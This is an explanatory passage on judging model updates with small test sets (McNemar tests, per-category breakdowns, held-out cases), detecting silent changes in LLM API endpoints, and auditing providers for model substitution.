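The rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% could be due to chance, because the versions disagree on only 18 of the 60 cases, and those split 12 to 6 in the update's favor. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 24% of the time (the exact McNemar test). The smallest difference the test could reliably find is roughly 2.8 × √(q/n), where q is the share of cases on which the versions disagree and n is the number of cases. Here that is 2.8 × √(0.3/60), or about 20 points, so a test of this size would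 usually fail to confirm a real 10-point gain. *Qistas* (2026) calculates that reliably detecting even a three-to-one split takes about 30 disagreements.

The breakdown by type of email is more worrying than the total. On questions about VAT, a sales tax, the new version broke five cases and fixed none. If the two versions were equally good, five disagreements would all go the same way about 6% of the time, and the chance of seeing this in at least one of four kinds of email is higher. The bookkeepers therefore follow their third rule and collect 15 more VAT emails. The old version gets 13 right and the new one 6, with eight newly broken and one newly fixed. Equally good versions would produce a split this uneven 4% of the time. This second result is fairer evidence than the first because the bookkeepers chose to test VAT questions before seeing it.

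The other bookkeeper then compares drafts from the 36 original cases that both versions got right, without knowing which version wrote which draft. The bookkeeper prefers the new version's draft in 20 cases and the old version's in 10, and rates 6 as ties. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time, so the new version's drafts may read a little better.

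The firm decides to keep both versions, using the old one for VAT questions and the new one for everything else. On the other three kinds of email, the new version was right in 44 cases out of 50, compared with 33 for the old one. It corrected 12 of the old version's mistakes and got one email wrong that the old version had right. If the versions were equally good, the chance of a split as uneven as 12 to 1 would be about 0.3%. The firm chose which of the four kinds to leave out after seeing the results, so that chance should be multiplied by four, but it is still only about 1%.

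If the old version had been about to disappear, or switching had been too much trouble, the decision would have depended on how much harm each kind of error does. In the original 60 cases, the new version made five more errors on VAT and 11 fewer elsewhere. It would do more harm overall if a VAT error were more than 2.2 times (11/5) as harmful as other errors, which is likely if clients could face penalties. The firm could still adopt it and check every VAT reply by hand.

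A clean test result does not prove that a new version is safe. A version that breaks none of 60 test cases could still break up to about 5% of all cases, because a version that breaks 5% would pass a test of that size about one time in 20. If one serious error would be a disaster, the work needs more test cases or a person checking every answer.

### Rerunning the set and detecting silent changes

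The firm should run its test cases again after the next announced update, and from time to time when no update has been announced. Some cases will change from right to wrong by chance, and others from wrong to right. If the system hasn't changed, the number of changes in each direction should be similar.

The set also becomes a less reliable test if people keep using it to improve their prompts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that repeated adjustments can raise the score on a fixed set without helping on new cases, and that fixing one problem with a prompt may cause others that go unnoticed. It recommends setting aside some cases that are never used to guide changes, and adding new ones periodically. The bookkeepers could use 40 of their emails to revise their prompts and keep 20 for the final check.

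People who use a model through a programming interface can also run a cheaper test every hour or every day. Software by Chauvin and colleagues tracks the probabilities a model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply. These vary even when the model stays the same, so the software compares their averages from two periods, then shuffles the records between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. On small models the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at one OpenAI model's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities.

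*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids that problem by looking for prompts on which two first words are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its lowest, a model answers most prompts with the same first word every time, but on these it alternates. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one word appears. The method works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five whose replies vary.
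2. Record 50 replies to each of the five.
3. Later, send each prompt three more times and compare the replies with the record.

Using only one prompt would give too many false alarms, because an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely words gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts would each give a repeated word in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

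Other tests check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. A provider might send only some requests to a cheaper substitute, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and answer those with the genuine model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, report a test that needs only a few hundred queries to detect substitution when it affects 10% of requests. The test also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints they tried. But it scores the replies with a local copy of the model, so it suits only models whose weights are public.

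An alarm from any of these tests is only a reason to rerun the saved cases, because the change behind it may harm a user's results, improve them or make no difference (*Ventor-QTest*, 2026). People who use only a chat page can't run these tests, so they have to start with their saved cases.
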